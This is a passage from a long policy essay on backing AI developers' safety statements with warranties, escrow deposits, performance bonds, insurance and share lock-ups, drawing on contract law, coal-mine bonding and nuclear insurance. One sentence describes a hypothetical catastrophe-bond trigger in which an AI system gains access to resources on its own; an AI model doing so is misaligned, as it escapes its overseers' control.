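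The limits on liability would matter even if the developer had warranted the safeguard. Suppose the hospital pays $2 million a year for the model and loses $30 million because the safeguard was missing. It could normally recover $2 million at most, and perhaps less, because all three developers exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. A year's fees from every customer would add up to a very large sum, but OpenAI and Anthropic require each customer to bring its own case before a private arbitrator and rule out class actions. Because arbitration is private, one customer might prove a safety statement false without any other customer hearing about it.

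OpenAI's limit on its liability does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which could cover a statement that its executives knew was false. In its terms for government agencies, the limit also does not apply to fraud, or to injury or death caused by OpenAI's negligence. OpenAI cannot make material changes to those terms unless the agency signs them. A buyer with enough bargaining power can evidently get more than the standard terms.

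The only exception Anthropic lists to its limit on damages is for indemnities. However, California law governs most of its customers' contracts, and the California Supreme Court held in 2025 that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. A customer that proved fraud might therefore recover more than Anthropic's limit, but proving only a broken warranty would not be enough.

Customers also take on some risks. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make customers responsible for supervising AI agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. OpenAI gives no warranty for previews and other early releases, where untested safeguards may be most likely to fail.

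### How a published claim could become a warranty

Under the commercial code that nearly every US state has adopted, a seller's statement of fact about goods becomes an express warranty if it is part of the basis of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one. Puffery and opinion don't count, but a claim such as "our filter checks every request" might.

In 2010 a California appeal court applied the rule to an ultrasonic dental scaler. Dentists alleged that the device was unsafe for the procedures recommended in the maker's directions. The directions came in the box, so many of the dentists would have read them only after buying. The court held that the dentists did not have to prove they had relied on the directions.

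A developer has two good defenses against a claim that its published safety statement is a warranty. The Uniform Commercial Code's warranty rules cover goods, and a model that runs on the developer's own servers looks more like a service, to which ordinary contract law applies. The developer can also cite the clause that makes the written contract the entire agreement, which a court will often enforce against a customer who relies on a blog post or a sales call.

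OpenAI's warranty might cover its system cards. OpenAI warrants that its services will match the "Documentation" in all material respects, and defines this as the "documentation OpenAI provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card is a document about the service that OpenAI makes publicly available. If it counts as Documentation, the entire-agreement clause does not exclude it, because the warranty that refers to it is part of the agreement.

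No court has publicly decided this. OpenAI would argue that "documentation" in a software contract means technical manuals. Its service terms use the word for its developer guides. The customer could reply that OpenAI chose a much wider definition for the warranty. The customer's reading fits the words, but a judge or arbitrator who knows the software industry could easily prefer OpenAI's.

Even on the wide reading, OpenAI warrants only how the service performs. If a system card reported that the model refuses 99% of requests for help with biological weapons, and the model that customers received refused 80%, the service would not match the card. If the card falsely reported that outside biologists had tested the model, the customer would have a weaker claim, since the service might still perform as described.

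Anthropic's customers have a weaker basis for a claim. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, include a warranty that performing the contract will not violate its "corporate rules". A customer could argue that these rules include the Responsible Scaling Policy, so that supplying a model in breach of the policy would break the warranty. An arbitrator would more likely read the phrase to mean the company's charter and bylaws.

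Anthropic also promises to comply with the laws that apply to its provision of the services. If it broke SB 53 by publishing a false statement about catastrophic risk, a customer might claim breach of contract, even though only the attorney general can seek the statutory penalty. The customer would have to show that SB 53 regulates the provision of the services, not just what the company publishes, and that the false statement cost it money. Ambiguity in the clause may not help the customer, because Anthropic's terms treat neither party as the drafter and so block the usual argument for reading an ambiguous clause against the company that wrote it.

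A fraud claim can get around these clauses. The California Supreme Court held in 2013 that a written contract does not stop a party from proving that the other side lied to obtain it. In that case, a lender had allegedly promised a couple two years before it would collect their debt, but the document they signed gave them three months. Unlike in a warranty claim, though, the customer would have to prove that the developer knew its statement was false and that the customer relied on it.

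A customer can enforce a warranty without believing it. In the 1980s, the broadcaster CBS agreed to buy a group of magazines from the publisher Ziff-Davis, which warranted the magazines' accounts. CBS came to doubt the accounts but completed the purchase anyway. New York's highest court ruled in 1990 that CBS could still sue, because it had paid for a promise that the accounts were accurate. A hospital could similarly treat an AI developer's safety warranty as something it had bought, even if it doubted the developer's honesty.

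OpenAI already uses a contract in this way for information security. It promises business customers that it will comply with a published list of security measures, and if it does not, it accepts liability for indirect losses up to the contract's overall liability limit. Customers can ask once a year for the latest independent audit reports, and can terminate the contract promptly if OpenAI materially weakens the measures. Nothing obvious prevents a developer from adding a second list of precise safety statements, though it would probably want to keep that list short.

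### Escrow in company sales

A warranty is worth only as much as the customer can collect on it. Buyers of companies face a similar problem, because the sellers may have spent or distributed the money by the time a false statement comes to light. Buyers therefore often keep part of the price in escrow.

In the sale contract, the sellers make representations, for instance that the accounts are accurate and that no undisclosed lawsuits are pending. They list any exceptions in a separate schedule. On a $100 million sale, the buyer might pay the sellers $90 million and send $10 million to a bank acting as escrow agent. The representations survive for an agreed period, during which the buyer can make claims.

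If the buyer discovers an unlisted $3 million lawsuit, it sends the sellers and the bank a claim notice with the facts and an estimate of its loss. The sellers typically have about 30 days to object, and the bank pays if they don't. If they do object, the two sides negotiate and, if that fails, go to a court or an arbitrator, or to an independent accountant if the dispute is about the accounts. The bank then pays only on joint instructions or a final decision, without judging the claim itself. If the claim is still unresolved when the survival period ends, the bank keeps the disputed $3 million and returns the other $7 million to the sellers.

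Annual studies by SRS Acquiom, which administers such escrows, have in recent years found a typical deposit of about 10% of the price when the buyer has no insurance against false representations, and nearer 0.5% when it does. Survival periods of 12 to 18 months are common. AIG, a large insurer of these deals, reported in 2018 that buyers had claimed on roughly one in five of its policies, often over financial statements.

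The buyer of a company can prove that the seller's representations were false much more easily than an AI developer's customer could, because after the sale the buyer owns the company's files and employs the people who wrote them. A customer with a warranty from an AI developer owns none of the evidence, so an escrow for safety statements would have to give somebody access to it.

### Building an escrow for a safety statement

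No AI developer is publicly known to have put money or shares in escrow to back a safety statement. The following design is therefore hypothetical, though most of its parts are ordinary commercial practice.

The parties would start with one exact sentence. The developer might replace "Outside biologists tested the model", which is too vague, with "Before we released the model on 1 March 2027, at least five biologists employed by the laboratory named below spent a total of at least 400 hours trying to obtain help with biological weapons from the version we released, and our system card reports every success they had." The parties could check each element against records such as time sheets, invoices, access logs and the laboratory's own copy of the results.

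The developer would next pay a deposit, preferably in Treasury bills (short-term US government debt) rather than its own shares, because a finding that the company lied would probably reduce the shares' value just as they were forfeited. A bank with no other significant business with the developer would hold the deposit and follow the instructions of whoever decides the claim.

A biosecurity charity could be the beneficiary. It would sign the contract as a party, accept duties such as receiving and screening complaints, and have the right to make a claim. Because it would have no loss of its own, it might not look hard for evidence. The contract could therefore pay 5% of any forfeited money to the person whose information led to the finding of falsehood, unless they had helped to create the falsehood.

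The trigger would be a written finding by a three-person panel that the sentence was materially false on 1 March 2027. The contract would need rules on proof, missing records and deadlines. The developer and the charity would each choose one panel member, and a professional body would choose the chair. The contract should describe the members as experts deciding a question of fact, rather than as arbitrators with power over the whole dispute. Courts in Delaware and England distinguish between the two, and rarely reopen the factual findings of an expert the parties agreed to trust. Questions about what the contract means could go to a court.

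The charity would have 18 months to make a claim. If it made none by 1 September 2028, the bank would return the deposit with interest.

### The same escrow in numbers

In the easier of the earlier examples, a statement was worth $500 million and had a 20% chance of being exposed if false, so it had to be backed by at least $2.5 billion.

The escrow contract gives the panel access to the time sheets and logs, and lets it interview the biologists. Assume that this raises the chance of exposing a lie to 80%, and that a true statement has a 1% chance of failing. The minimum deposit falls to $625 million, so a deposit of $1 billion leaves some margin. A developer that lied would gain $500 million and lose $800 million on average.

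An honest developer would lose an average of $10 million through wrong findings. Tying up its money for 18 months would cost it another $90 million, if it could earn six percentage points a year more by investing in its own business than it earns on Treasury bills. It would still be $400 million better off for making the statement. At $60 million a year, however, the cost of tying up the money would eliminate that gain after a little over eight years in total, which is a reason not to leave the deposit in place for five or ten years.

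Suppose the developer deposits $1 billion of its own shares, and the panel's finding halves the share price. The charity receives $500 million. A developer that lied would forfeit only $400 million on average, less than the lie was worth, although its other shareholders would also lose money when the price fell. The developer could deposit $2 billion of shares instead, or promise to add more if the price falls, but a company in trouble may be unable to keep that promise.

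Suppose a former employee tells the charity on 1 June 2028 that the biologists tested an earlier version of the model, and the charity sends a claim notice the same day. The developer objects on 1 July and hands over its records by 31 July. The bank keeps the deposit past 1 September because the claim is pending. The panel compares the version number in the laboratory's logs with the one in the release records, and finds on 29 October that they differ.

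Forfeiting the whole $1 billion for testing the wrong version would be harsh, since the biologists did test something. The parties could agree in advance on a forfeit of $300 million if the wrong version was tested and $1 billion if no test took place. If pretending to have tested the right version was worth $200 million, an 80% chance of losing $300 million would still deter it, because the expected loss is $240 million.

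### Who can claim if the public is the beneficiary

A developer might prefer to promise the money to "the public", but that could leave nobody able to collect it. Residents of East Los Angeles once sued three companies that had taken government money and promised to create jobs for people in the area. The California Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that the residents could not enforce the promises, because the government had not meant its contracts to give them that right.

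Since 2019, California courts deciding whether an outsider can enforce a contract have asked whether benefiting the outsider was a motivating purpose of the parties, and whether letting the outsider sue fits the contract's aims. OpenAI's contracts with ordinary customers state that no third party has any rights under them. An escrow contract could state that third parties do have rights, but a court would still have to decide which of several million people may sue and who gets the money. Making the charity a party to the contract avoids this problem. In most states the attorney general supervises charities and could step in if this one neglected its duties.

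### The rule against penalties

The amounts above may be hard to enforce under American contract law. Courts generally enforce an agreed sum for breach of contract, called liquidated damages, only if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss. Bauer's feasibility condition is based on this limit. A much larger sum is a penalty, which is a problem for a $1 billion payment to a charity that would have lost nothing from the breach.

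In California, an agreed sum in a business contract is valid unless the party challenging it proves that it was unreasonable when the parties signed. The developer would therefore have to argue in public that its own pledge was excessive. The embarrassment might not deter a company about to lose $1 billion.

English law is more flexible. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld a contract under which a man who sold his advertising business lost tens of millions of dollars in later payments for competing with the buyer. In a case decided at the same time, it also upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had suffered no direct loss. Both claimants had a legitimate interest in the other party's behaviour. A biosecurity charity could plausibly claim such an interest in truthful statements about biological risk, but it is very uncertain whether that would justify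 $1 billion.

The developer could also agree to make a donation if the panel reached a certain finding, without promising that its statement is true. The payment would then not be damages for a broken promise, so the rule against penalties might not apply. This is probably the best structure, but a court could still treat the donation as a penalty. In 1998 the California Supreme Court considered a loan with a fee for early repayment, which the lender waived only for borrowers who had never paid late. Despite the fee's form, the court treated it as a punishment for late payment and refused to enforce it.

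Under any of these rules, it would help if the parties used a graded scale of payments and made a written record, at the time, of how they chose the amounts. A statute authorising safety escrows would settle the matter.

### Would directors be allowed to sign?

Directors must act in the company's interests, and a shareholder might object if the board let three experts decide what happens to $1 billion. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) addresses a similar objection to a different pledge. It proposes that AI companies sign binding agreements to donate a meaningful part of their profits if those profits ever become extraordinary, for example more than 1% of the world's economic output (over $1 trillion a year today).

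"The Windfall Clause" argues that American corporate law permits directors to pledge to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The pledge's expected cost is low because such profits are unlikely, and it could improve the company's relations with employees, customers, citizens and governments. The paper also presents the pledge as a credible way for a developer to show its commitment to the common good, which is close to the purpose of a safety escrow.

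The argument carries over fairly well to an honest developer. In the example above, its directors would be accepting an average cost of $100 million in return for a benefit of $500 million, and courts seldom second-guess such a decision if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest. But an escrow differs from the Windfall Clause in two ways. A company owes money under the clause only when it is extremely rich, whereas it would forfeit an escrow during a scandal, when it may badly need cash. The escrow also ties up money from the first day. Given these risks, the board should check the statement thoroughly before it approves the deposit. Directors who don't would have trouble showing that they were informed, so the escrow has the useful side effect of encouraging such checks.

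The Windfall Clause also addresses the problem of standing. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that companies contract with the organisations that distribute the donations, so that somebody identifiable can demand payment.

### Changing the contract and going bankrupt

Parties to a contract can usually agree to change or cancel it at any time. Anthropic can change its standard customer terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively, so a safety warranty in those terms could disappear before the next model is released. An escrow should last longer than such a warranty might, and the developer should not be able to change it alone.

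The charity could still agree to weaken the contract. Suppose it believes it has a 50% chance of winning a $1 billion claim, and the developer offers $200 million to drop it. A cautious charity with a small budget may well accept. The contract could require the attorney general's consent to any settlement or amendment, or at least require that the terms be published in advance. Otherwise the developer could buy its way out cheaply, and a developer that intended to lie would take that into account from the start.

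Escrow is most useful if the developer goes bankrupt. A customer with an ordinary warranty claim is an unsecured creditor and may receive a few cents on the dollar. Money in a properly drafted escrow generally stays outside the bankrupt company's estate, although the estate includes the company's right to get the money back if no claim succeeds. The charity would be paid in full if the panel upheld its claim, though bankruptcy proceedings might delay the payment.

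Companies that were already insolvent are an exception. Under federal bankruptcy law, a trustee can recover what a company transferred in the two years before it filed for bankruptcy, if it was insolvent at the time and did not receive reasonably equivalent value. State laws often allow about four years. If the developer in the example filed in January 2029, its deposit of March 2027 would fall within both periods. The charity would have to show that the developer was solvent in 2027, or that the credibility the developer gained was worth the money it put at risk. Choosing a financially sound developer would protect the charity better.

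### OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general

A public authority can obtain promises that no customer could negotiate. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. Because the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the foundation, OpenAI needed them not to oppose the change. They agreed after OpenAI made a series of commitments.

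On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and not the shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions, including halting a model's release. The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. OpenAI also agreed to notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

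These undertakings avoid several problems with a private escrow. The attorneys general have clear authority over the charity, they did not have to show that they had lost money, and OpenAI cannot quietly persuade a small counterparty to release it from its promises. Some of the promises are also easy to check. If the committee ordered a halt and the company released the model anyway, the minutes and the release date would prove the breach. It would be much harder to prove that a director had considered shareholders' profits during a discussion of safety.

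But OpenAI promised mainly to govern itself in a certain way, and did not guarantee that its system cards are accurate. It also put up no money that it would automatically forfeit if it broke its promises. An attorney general who suspects a breach has to investigate, decide whether to sue, and persuade a judge to order a remedy. California's dispute with OpenAI over its subpoenas shows how slow even the early steps can be.

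The attorneys general could have asked for a deposit as well. In October 2025 OpenAI needed their cooperation to complete a reorganisation worth far more to it than $1 billion, so the attorneys general had more bargaining power than any customer is likely to have. The next opportunity may be the settlement of one of the state suits, in which OpenAI could agree to put money in escrow to back a specific claim about how it isolates its test environments.

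## Performance bonds and insurance

The escrow for the biosecurity statement locked up $1 billion of the developer's money for 18 months. A performance bond could put the same sum at risk while tying up much less of the developer's money, because a third party promises to pay. Insurance also uses a third party's money, but the insurer normally bears the loss itself, so insurance can weaken the penalty for lying. No AI developer has publicly announced a bond behind a safety statement, but coal companies have had to post bonds for decades, and nuclear operators have had to carry insurance for even longer.

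### How a performance bond works

Under a performance bond, a surety (usually an insurance company) pays a beneficiary if the developer doesn't meet its obligation. In the biosecurity example, the beneficiary would be the charity, and the surety would pay it if the panel found that the statement was false.

The developer pays the surety a premium. For a construction company in good financial health, this is often 1% to 3% of the sum guaranteed. The developer also signs an indemnity agreement, promising to repay whatever the surety pays out, plus costs. If the surety doubts it will be repaid, it asks for collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit.

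Suppose the surety charges 2% a year for a $1 billion bond and takes $300 million in cash as collateral. Over 18 months, the premium is $30 million, and tying up the collateral costs another $27 million at the six percentage points a year assumed for the escrow. The total is $57 million, compared with $90 million for the escrow.

If the panel finds the statement false, the charity sends the finding to the surety and claims the $1 billion. Under a traditional bond, the surety could raise most of the developer's defences and reopen the dispute. The parties should therefore use an on-demand bond, under which the surety must pay when it receives a specified document, in this case the panel's written finding. After paying, the surety keeps the $300 million of collateral and demands the other $700 million from the developer.

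This right to recover is the main difference from insurance. An insurer expects to pay for some of its customers' losses and generally cannot recover the money from them, whereas a surety expects almost no losses and charges a premium that is more like a fee for lending its credit. If the customer lied to get the policy or bond, an insurer can often cancel the policy, but a surety generally still has to pay an innocent beneficiary.

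### When a surety has reason to inspect

A surety has to pay first and may never recover the money from the developer, so it has reason to examine the developer closely before it signs. Construction sureties study a builder's accounts, past projects and current workload. An AI developer's surety could ask for the biologists' time sheets and the test logs, and refuse the bond if they were missing.

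How carefully the surety investigates depends on the developer's finances. Suppose the surety thinks there is a 10% chance that the statement is false, and an 80% chance that the panel would expose a false statement. The chance that the surety has to pay is then 8%. If there is a 50% chance that the developer couldn't repay the remaining $700 million, the surety's average loss is $28 million, nearly its whole premium, and it should inspect carefully. If the chance that the developer couldn't repay is only 1%, the average loss is $560,000, and the surety has more reason to check the developer's finances than its biosecurity tests.

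A surety that can recover its payout from the developer has little reason to check the statements of the richest developers. Anthropic has so much cash that a surety could guarantee $1 billion of its statements with almost no checking. One remedy would be to bar the surety from recovering the first 10%, so that it would lose $100 million whenever it had to pay, however rich the developer was. A developer that lied would still have to repay $900 million if exposed. At an 80% chance of exposure, it would repay $720 million on average, which is more than the $500 million the lie was worth.

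### Coal mines that guaranteed themselves

Under the federal Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, a coal company must post a bond guaranteeing that it will restore the land before it gets a mining permit. The regulator sets the amount at what it would cost the government to do the work if the company failed to, with a minimum of $10,000.

Regulators release the money in stages. A company can get up to 60% back once it has refilled and regraded the site and controlled the drainage, and more once plants are growing. It gets the rest only when restoration is complete and a further period has passed, normally five years after the last major replanting, or ten in dry regions. The regulator therefore keeps some of the money until it can see whether the land has recovered.

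The act also let regulators accept a company's own promise to pay, known as a self-bond, if the company passed certain financial tests. After coal prices fell, three of the largest American producers, Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy, filed for bankruptcy between August 2015 and April 2016, with about $2 billion of self-bonds between them. Wyoming held self-bonds of $411 million from Alpha and $486 million from Arch. In the bankruptcies, it settled for priority claims to $61 million and $75 million respectively, about 15% of each bond.

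Wyoming was lucky that the mines stayed open. The reorganised companies or their successors later replaced the self-bonds with other guarantees, and the state didn't have to pay for the clean-up. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, recommended that Congress consider abolishing self-bonding.

Third-party bonds can fail too. In 2020 the West Virginia coal company ERP Environmental Fund ran out of money and laid off its workers, leaving mine sites under more than 100 permits to be cleaned up. The state asked a court to appoint a receiver, partly because it feared that taking over all the sites would overwhelm its own reclamation fund. The state's legislative auditor found in 2021 that a single surety backed about two-thirds of West Virginia's coal reclamation bonds. If several of that surety's customers failed together, the surety might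 fail as well.

An AI developer that promises to pay penalties out of its own funds is offering a self-bond. Releasing collateral in stages would transfer well to AI. A developer could recover part of its collateral when an auditor confirmed that it had run a promised biosecurity test, and the rest when the period for claims ended. Determining whether a developer should forfeit its bond is harder than in mining, where an inspector can see whether a company has regraded a hillside.

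### How nuclear operators insure one another

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private companies wouldn't build nuclear plants if one accident could ruin them. Insurers at the time offered at most $60 million of cover per plant, so the government promised another $500 million. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with money from the industry.

Since January 2024, operators of large US nuclear plants have had to buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a possible 5% surcharge. Operators pay into this second layer only after an accident, and then at most about $25 million per reactor a year. With some 95 reactors, the two layers come to about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide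 what to do for the victims.

American insurers have never come close to that limit. They paid about $71 million for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Japan required ¥120 billion of cover for a large plant, but the operator of Fukushima has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation for the 2011 disaster, over 80 times as much.

The shared payments also give each operator a reason to worry about the others' safety. Soon after Three Mile Island, the operators set up an institute that inspects and grades their plants, and the industry's mutual property insurer considers those grades when setting premiums.

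AI developers could form a similar pool, but far fewer companies would share the cost. To match the second layer of nuclear coverage, five developers would each have to promise about $3 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller developer might not. The pool would also pay only after an accident, just as a nuclear operator that lies about its safety record owes the nuclear pool nothing if no accident follows.

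### Bonds against lies and bonds against harm

A bond against harm and a bond against false statements pay out in different cases. A developer might truthfully report that its model gave testers useful help with a biological weapon in 3 of 100 attempts, release the model anyway, and see somebody use it in an attack. The bond against harm would pay the victims, but the bond against false statements would pay nothing. If another developer claimed to have run a biosecurity test that it never ran, and its model never hurt anyone, only the bond against false statements would pay.

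A surety could also guarantee the $625 million needed to deter the biosecurity lie, but not the $200 billion cost of Ramakrishnan's catastrophe.

Legislative proposals have focused on harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. Unlike the institute's product liability bill, this one exempts businesses that deploy the models. A developer would owe the same damages whether it had lied about the danger or fully disclosed it. The summary doesn't mention any duty to carry insurance or post a bond, so a developer without enough assets to pay the damages could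 still leave most victims uncompensated.

A legislature could require insurance against harm, because even a careful company can have an accident, and a bond against false statements, with a right of recovery so that the money ultimately comes from the company that lied.

### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Insurers pass some of the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes to investors by selling catastrophe bonds. Investors earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes that AI developers sell catastrophe bonds too.

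Investors would put money into a separate legal entity, which would hold it in safe assets. The developer would pay them a yearly sum called a coupon. If no covered catastrophe happened, the investors would get their money back at the end of the term. If one did, the entity would use the money for compensation, and the investors, unlike a surety, could not recover their loss from the developer.

The proposal considers three kinds of trigger for payment. The first, a court award, is accurate but slow. The second is a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources on its own. This would allow faster payment, but it is hard to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe. The third is AI-related losses across the whole industry passing a threshold, which avoids arguments over which company was responsible but spreads the cost of one developer's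 carelessness over the others. For the near term, AI Frontiers suggests a combination in which a technical failure would move the money into escrow until a court confirmed liability.

The coupon would depend on expected losses. AI Frontiers assumes that investors would lose an average of 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that for taking such an uncertain risk, so the developer would pay 10% to 14% a year. If five developers each paid about $10 million, their $50 million would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The proposal suggests the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

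To encourage safety, developers with worse scores on an independent index would pay a higher coupon. The index is a good idea, but at this scale the incentive is tiny. If a developer had $100 million of cover and a bad score raised its coupon from 10% to 14%, it would pay an extra $4 million a year, an amount Anthropic earned in about half an hour in the summer of 2026. The index would also rely partly on information from the developers, so it would need its own protection against false statements.

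The bonds' price might be more useful than the cover they provide. AI Frontiers argues that if investors refused to buy the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse because they dislike an unfamiliar product. A 12% coupon is consistent with an expected loss of 2% a year if investors want a reward of five times the expected loss on top of the loss itself, and with 4% if they want a reward of only twice the loss. A change in the price of the same bond would be easier to interpret, particularly if it came straight after a safety report.

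The price would also be a very poor measure of the risk of the worst outcome, because investors have no financial reason to demand a higher coupon for a disaster in which nobody could spend the money. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes the related point that Anthropic's ordinary shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

### What AI developers could insure in 2026

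In January 2026 Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. According to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026), the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third removes cover for bodily injury and property damage under the part of a policy that insures a company's products and completed work, and would matter most to a company that sells AI models.

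Insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by the middle of the year, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing only allows an insurer to use the wording. Bloomberg Law describes the rollout so far as limited, while Rosanes (2026) emphasises its extent in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*. Both descriptions can be right, since thousands of policies are a small part of the American market. The law firm Jones Day still expected many traditional policies to cover AI losses (*“A-Eye” On Coverage*, 2026).

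Some insurers want much broader exclusions. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and said there had been very few claims so far (Saini 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh arranges cover for businesses, so it has an interest in keeping coverage broad.

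Other companies have begun to sell dedicated AI cover. Armilla AI (2026) announced in January that it had raised its limit to $25 million per organisation. Its policy covers losses including those from costly model errors, bad decisions by AI agents and damage to other people's property, and includes an independent assessment of the customer's system. Chaucer and Armilla AI's *Chaucer and Armilla Launch Vanguard AI* (2026) describes a package that keeps at least $25 million for AI liability separate from $10 million of cyber cover, so that AI claims don't use up the cyber cover. Cowbell plans to start selling a policy on 1 January 2027 to small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

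These insurance products can have large gaps. Bloomberg Law found that some cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, and that others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. A strict insurer could classify almost any large language model as a black box.

The leading developers need far more cover than this. OpenAI had secured only about $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money to insure itself, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement, five times OpenAI's cover.

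Anthropic warned in its prospectus that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* also quotes its warning that it might be unable to insure some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, "or at all". Investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion when it listed in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That is about 60,000 times Armilla's $25 million limit, so Anthropic's shares could back much larger pledges than these policies can.

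A developer may find it especially hard to insure its safety statements. Gardner and Rubin warn in *A Guide to AI Risk Management and Insurance for Modern Companies* that a company that calls its AI "safe" in a contract or sales material risks a claim for breach of warranty. According to Bloomberg Law, insurers may use contractual liability exclusions against AI claims. A developer that gave a hospital a safety warranty might therefore have to pay for a breach itself.

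### Would sureties and insurers take the risk?

Insurers normally set prices from years of past losses, and there is no such record for AI catastrophes. Nuclear insurers also began with hardly any record, and the government had to cover most of the risk. Cyber insurance developed without public money on that scale. National Law Review reports that traditional policies first covered hacking by default, then insurers added exclusions and a separate market developed. AI insurance may follow the same path, although the cyber market grew out of many ordinary losses and would be a poor guide to insuring a first catastrophe.

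A surety for a safety statement needs much less history, because it can examine the specific fact it guarantees. Specialist insurers already do this in part. According to Mondaq's *Insuring AI*, they want evidence such as test procedures and audit trails rather than a customer's assurances.

Correlated losses are a more serious objection. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims caused by a fault in a widely used model. Catastrophe bonds move some of that risk to other investors, but a disaster would probably also lower the price of AI shares, just when those investors were losing money on the bonds. AI Frontiers replies that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology stocks. They would want a higher coupon to cover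 the cost.

The payout on a bond against a false statement is capped, however many people the statement misled. Correlated losses can still be a problem if several developers rely on the same careless laboratory, or if one surety guarantees them all, as happened with West Virginia's mines.

It is also easier to find enough coverage for false statements than for harm. Sureties approved for US government work may not risk more than 10% of their capital on a single bond unless they share or reinsure the rest. A surety following that rule would need $10 billion of capital to guarantee $1 billion alone, but several smaller sureties could share the bond. A similar arrangement is unlikely to cover $200 billion. The entire cyber and AI insurance market is roughly $15 billion, according to Mondaq.

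Bonds favour rich companies. A surety might ask Anthropic for little or no collateral, but ask a new company for the whole sum in cash. The new company would then bear the same cost as with an escrow and pay the surety's premium as well. The size of the bond should at least depend on how much the developer would gain by lying. If a small developer would gain $5 million from a false statement, and a panel would expose the lie 80% of the time, a bond of a little over $6.25 million is enough to make lying unprofitable on average. Letting large developers guarantee themselves would make the inequality worse, and the coal bankruptcies show how quickly a strong balance sheet can weaken.

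The last objection is that insurers could pay for developers' lies. If an insurer covered the whole $1 billion penalty, a developer would lose little by publishing the false biosecurity statement. California law prevents the most obvious case, because an insurer there is not liable for a loss caused by the customer's wilful act. But a settlement can still leave the insurer paying for a lie, as with directors' insurance.

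Insurance for honest mistakes would be more useful. In the earlier example, a developer telling the truth still had a 1% chance of losing $1 billion through a wrong finding. A cautious board might stay silent because of that risk, but an insurer could take on the risk for perhaps $15 million to $20 million. To keep the policy from covering liars, the contract could require the panel to state whether the developer knew its statement was false or had no reasonable grounds for it. In either case, the insurer would owe nothing, and the surety would recover its money from the developer.

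## Lock-ups and clawbacks of executives' and employees' shares

Even if a surety recovers $1 billion from a developer that lied, the people who approved the lie may hardly notice, because all the shareholders bear the loss together. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was when it listed, $1 billion is about 0.07% of its value. A manager with $3 million of shares would lose roughly $2,000, a small loss to accept for getting a model released on time.

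Anyone who sells before the truth comes out loses even less. Suppose a false safety statement adds $5 to the share price, and an executive then sells 2 million shares. She gains an extra $10 million, and the people who bought her shares bear the loss when the price falls. They could sue her under Rule 10b-5, but would generally have to prove intent or recklessness. A lock-up could keep her from selling until someone checked the statement, and a clawback could take back some of what she earned.

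### Anthropic's lock-up

Insiders usually agree not to sell for about 180 days after a company goes public. Anthropic used a more complicated schedule for its offering in November 2026. Press figures for it differ, partly because the company enlarged the offering from 825 million shares to 980 million just before the listing. *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), a German report from after the final pricing, gives the revised maximums:

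| Date | Shares that holders may start to sell |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million |
| 15 December 2026 and 5 January 2027 | Up to 303 million on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February 2027 | Up to 353 million on each date |
| Two trading days after the 2026 annual results | Up to 1.7 billion |
| After the results for the first quarter of 2027, or by 17 May 2027 at the latest | About 3 billion |

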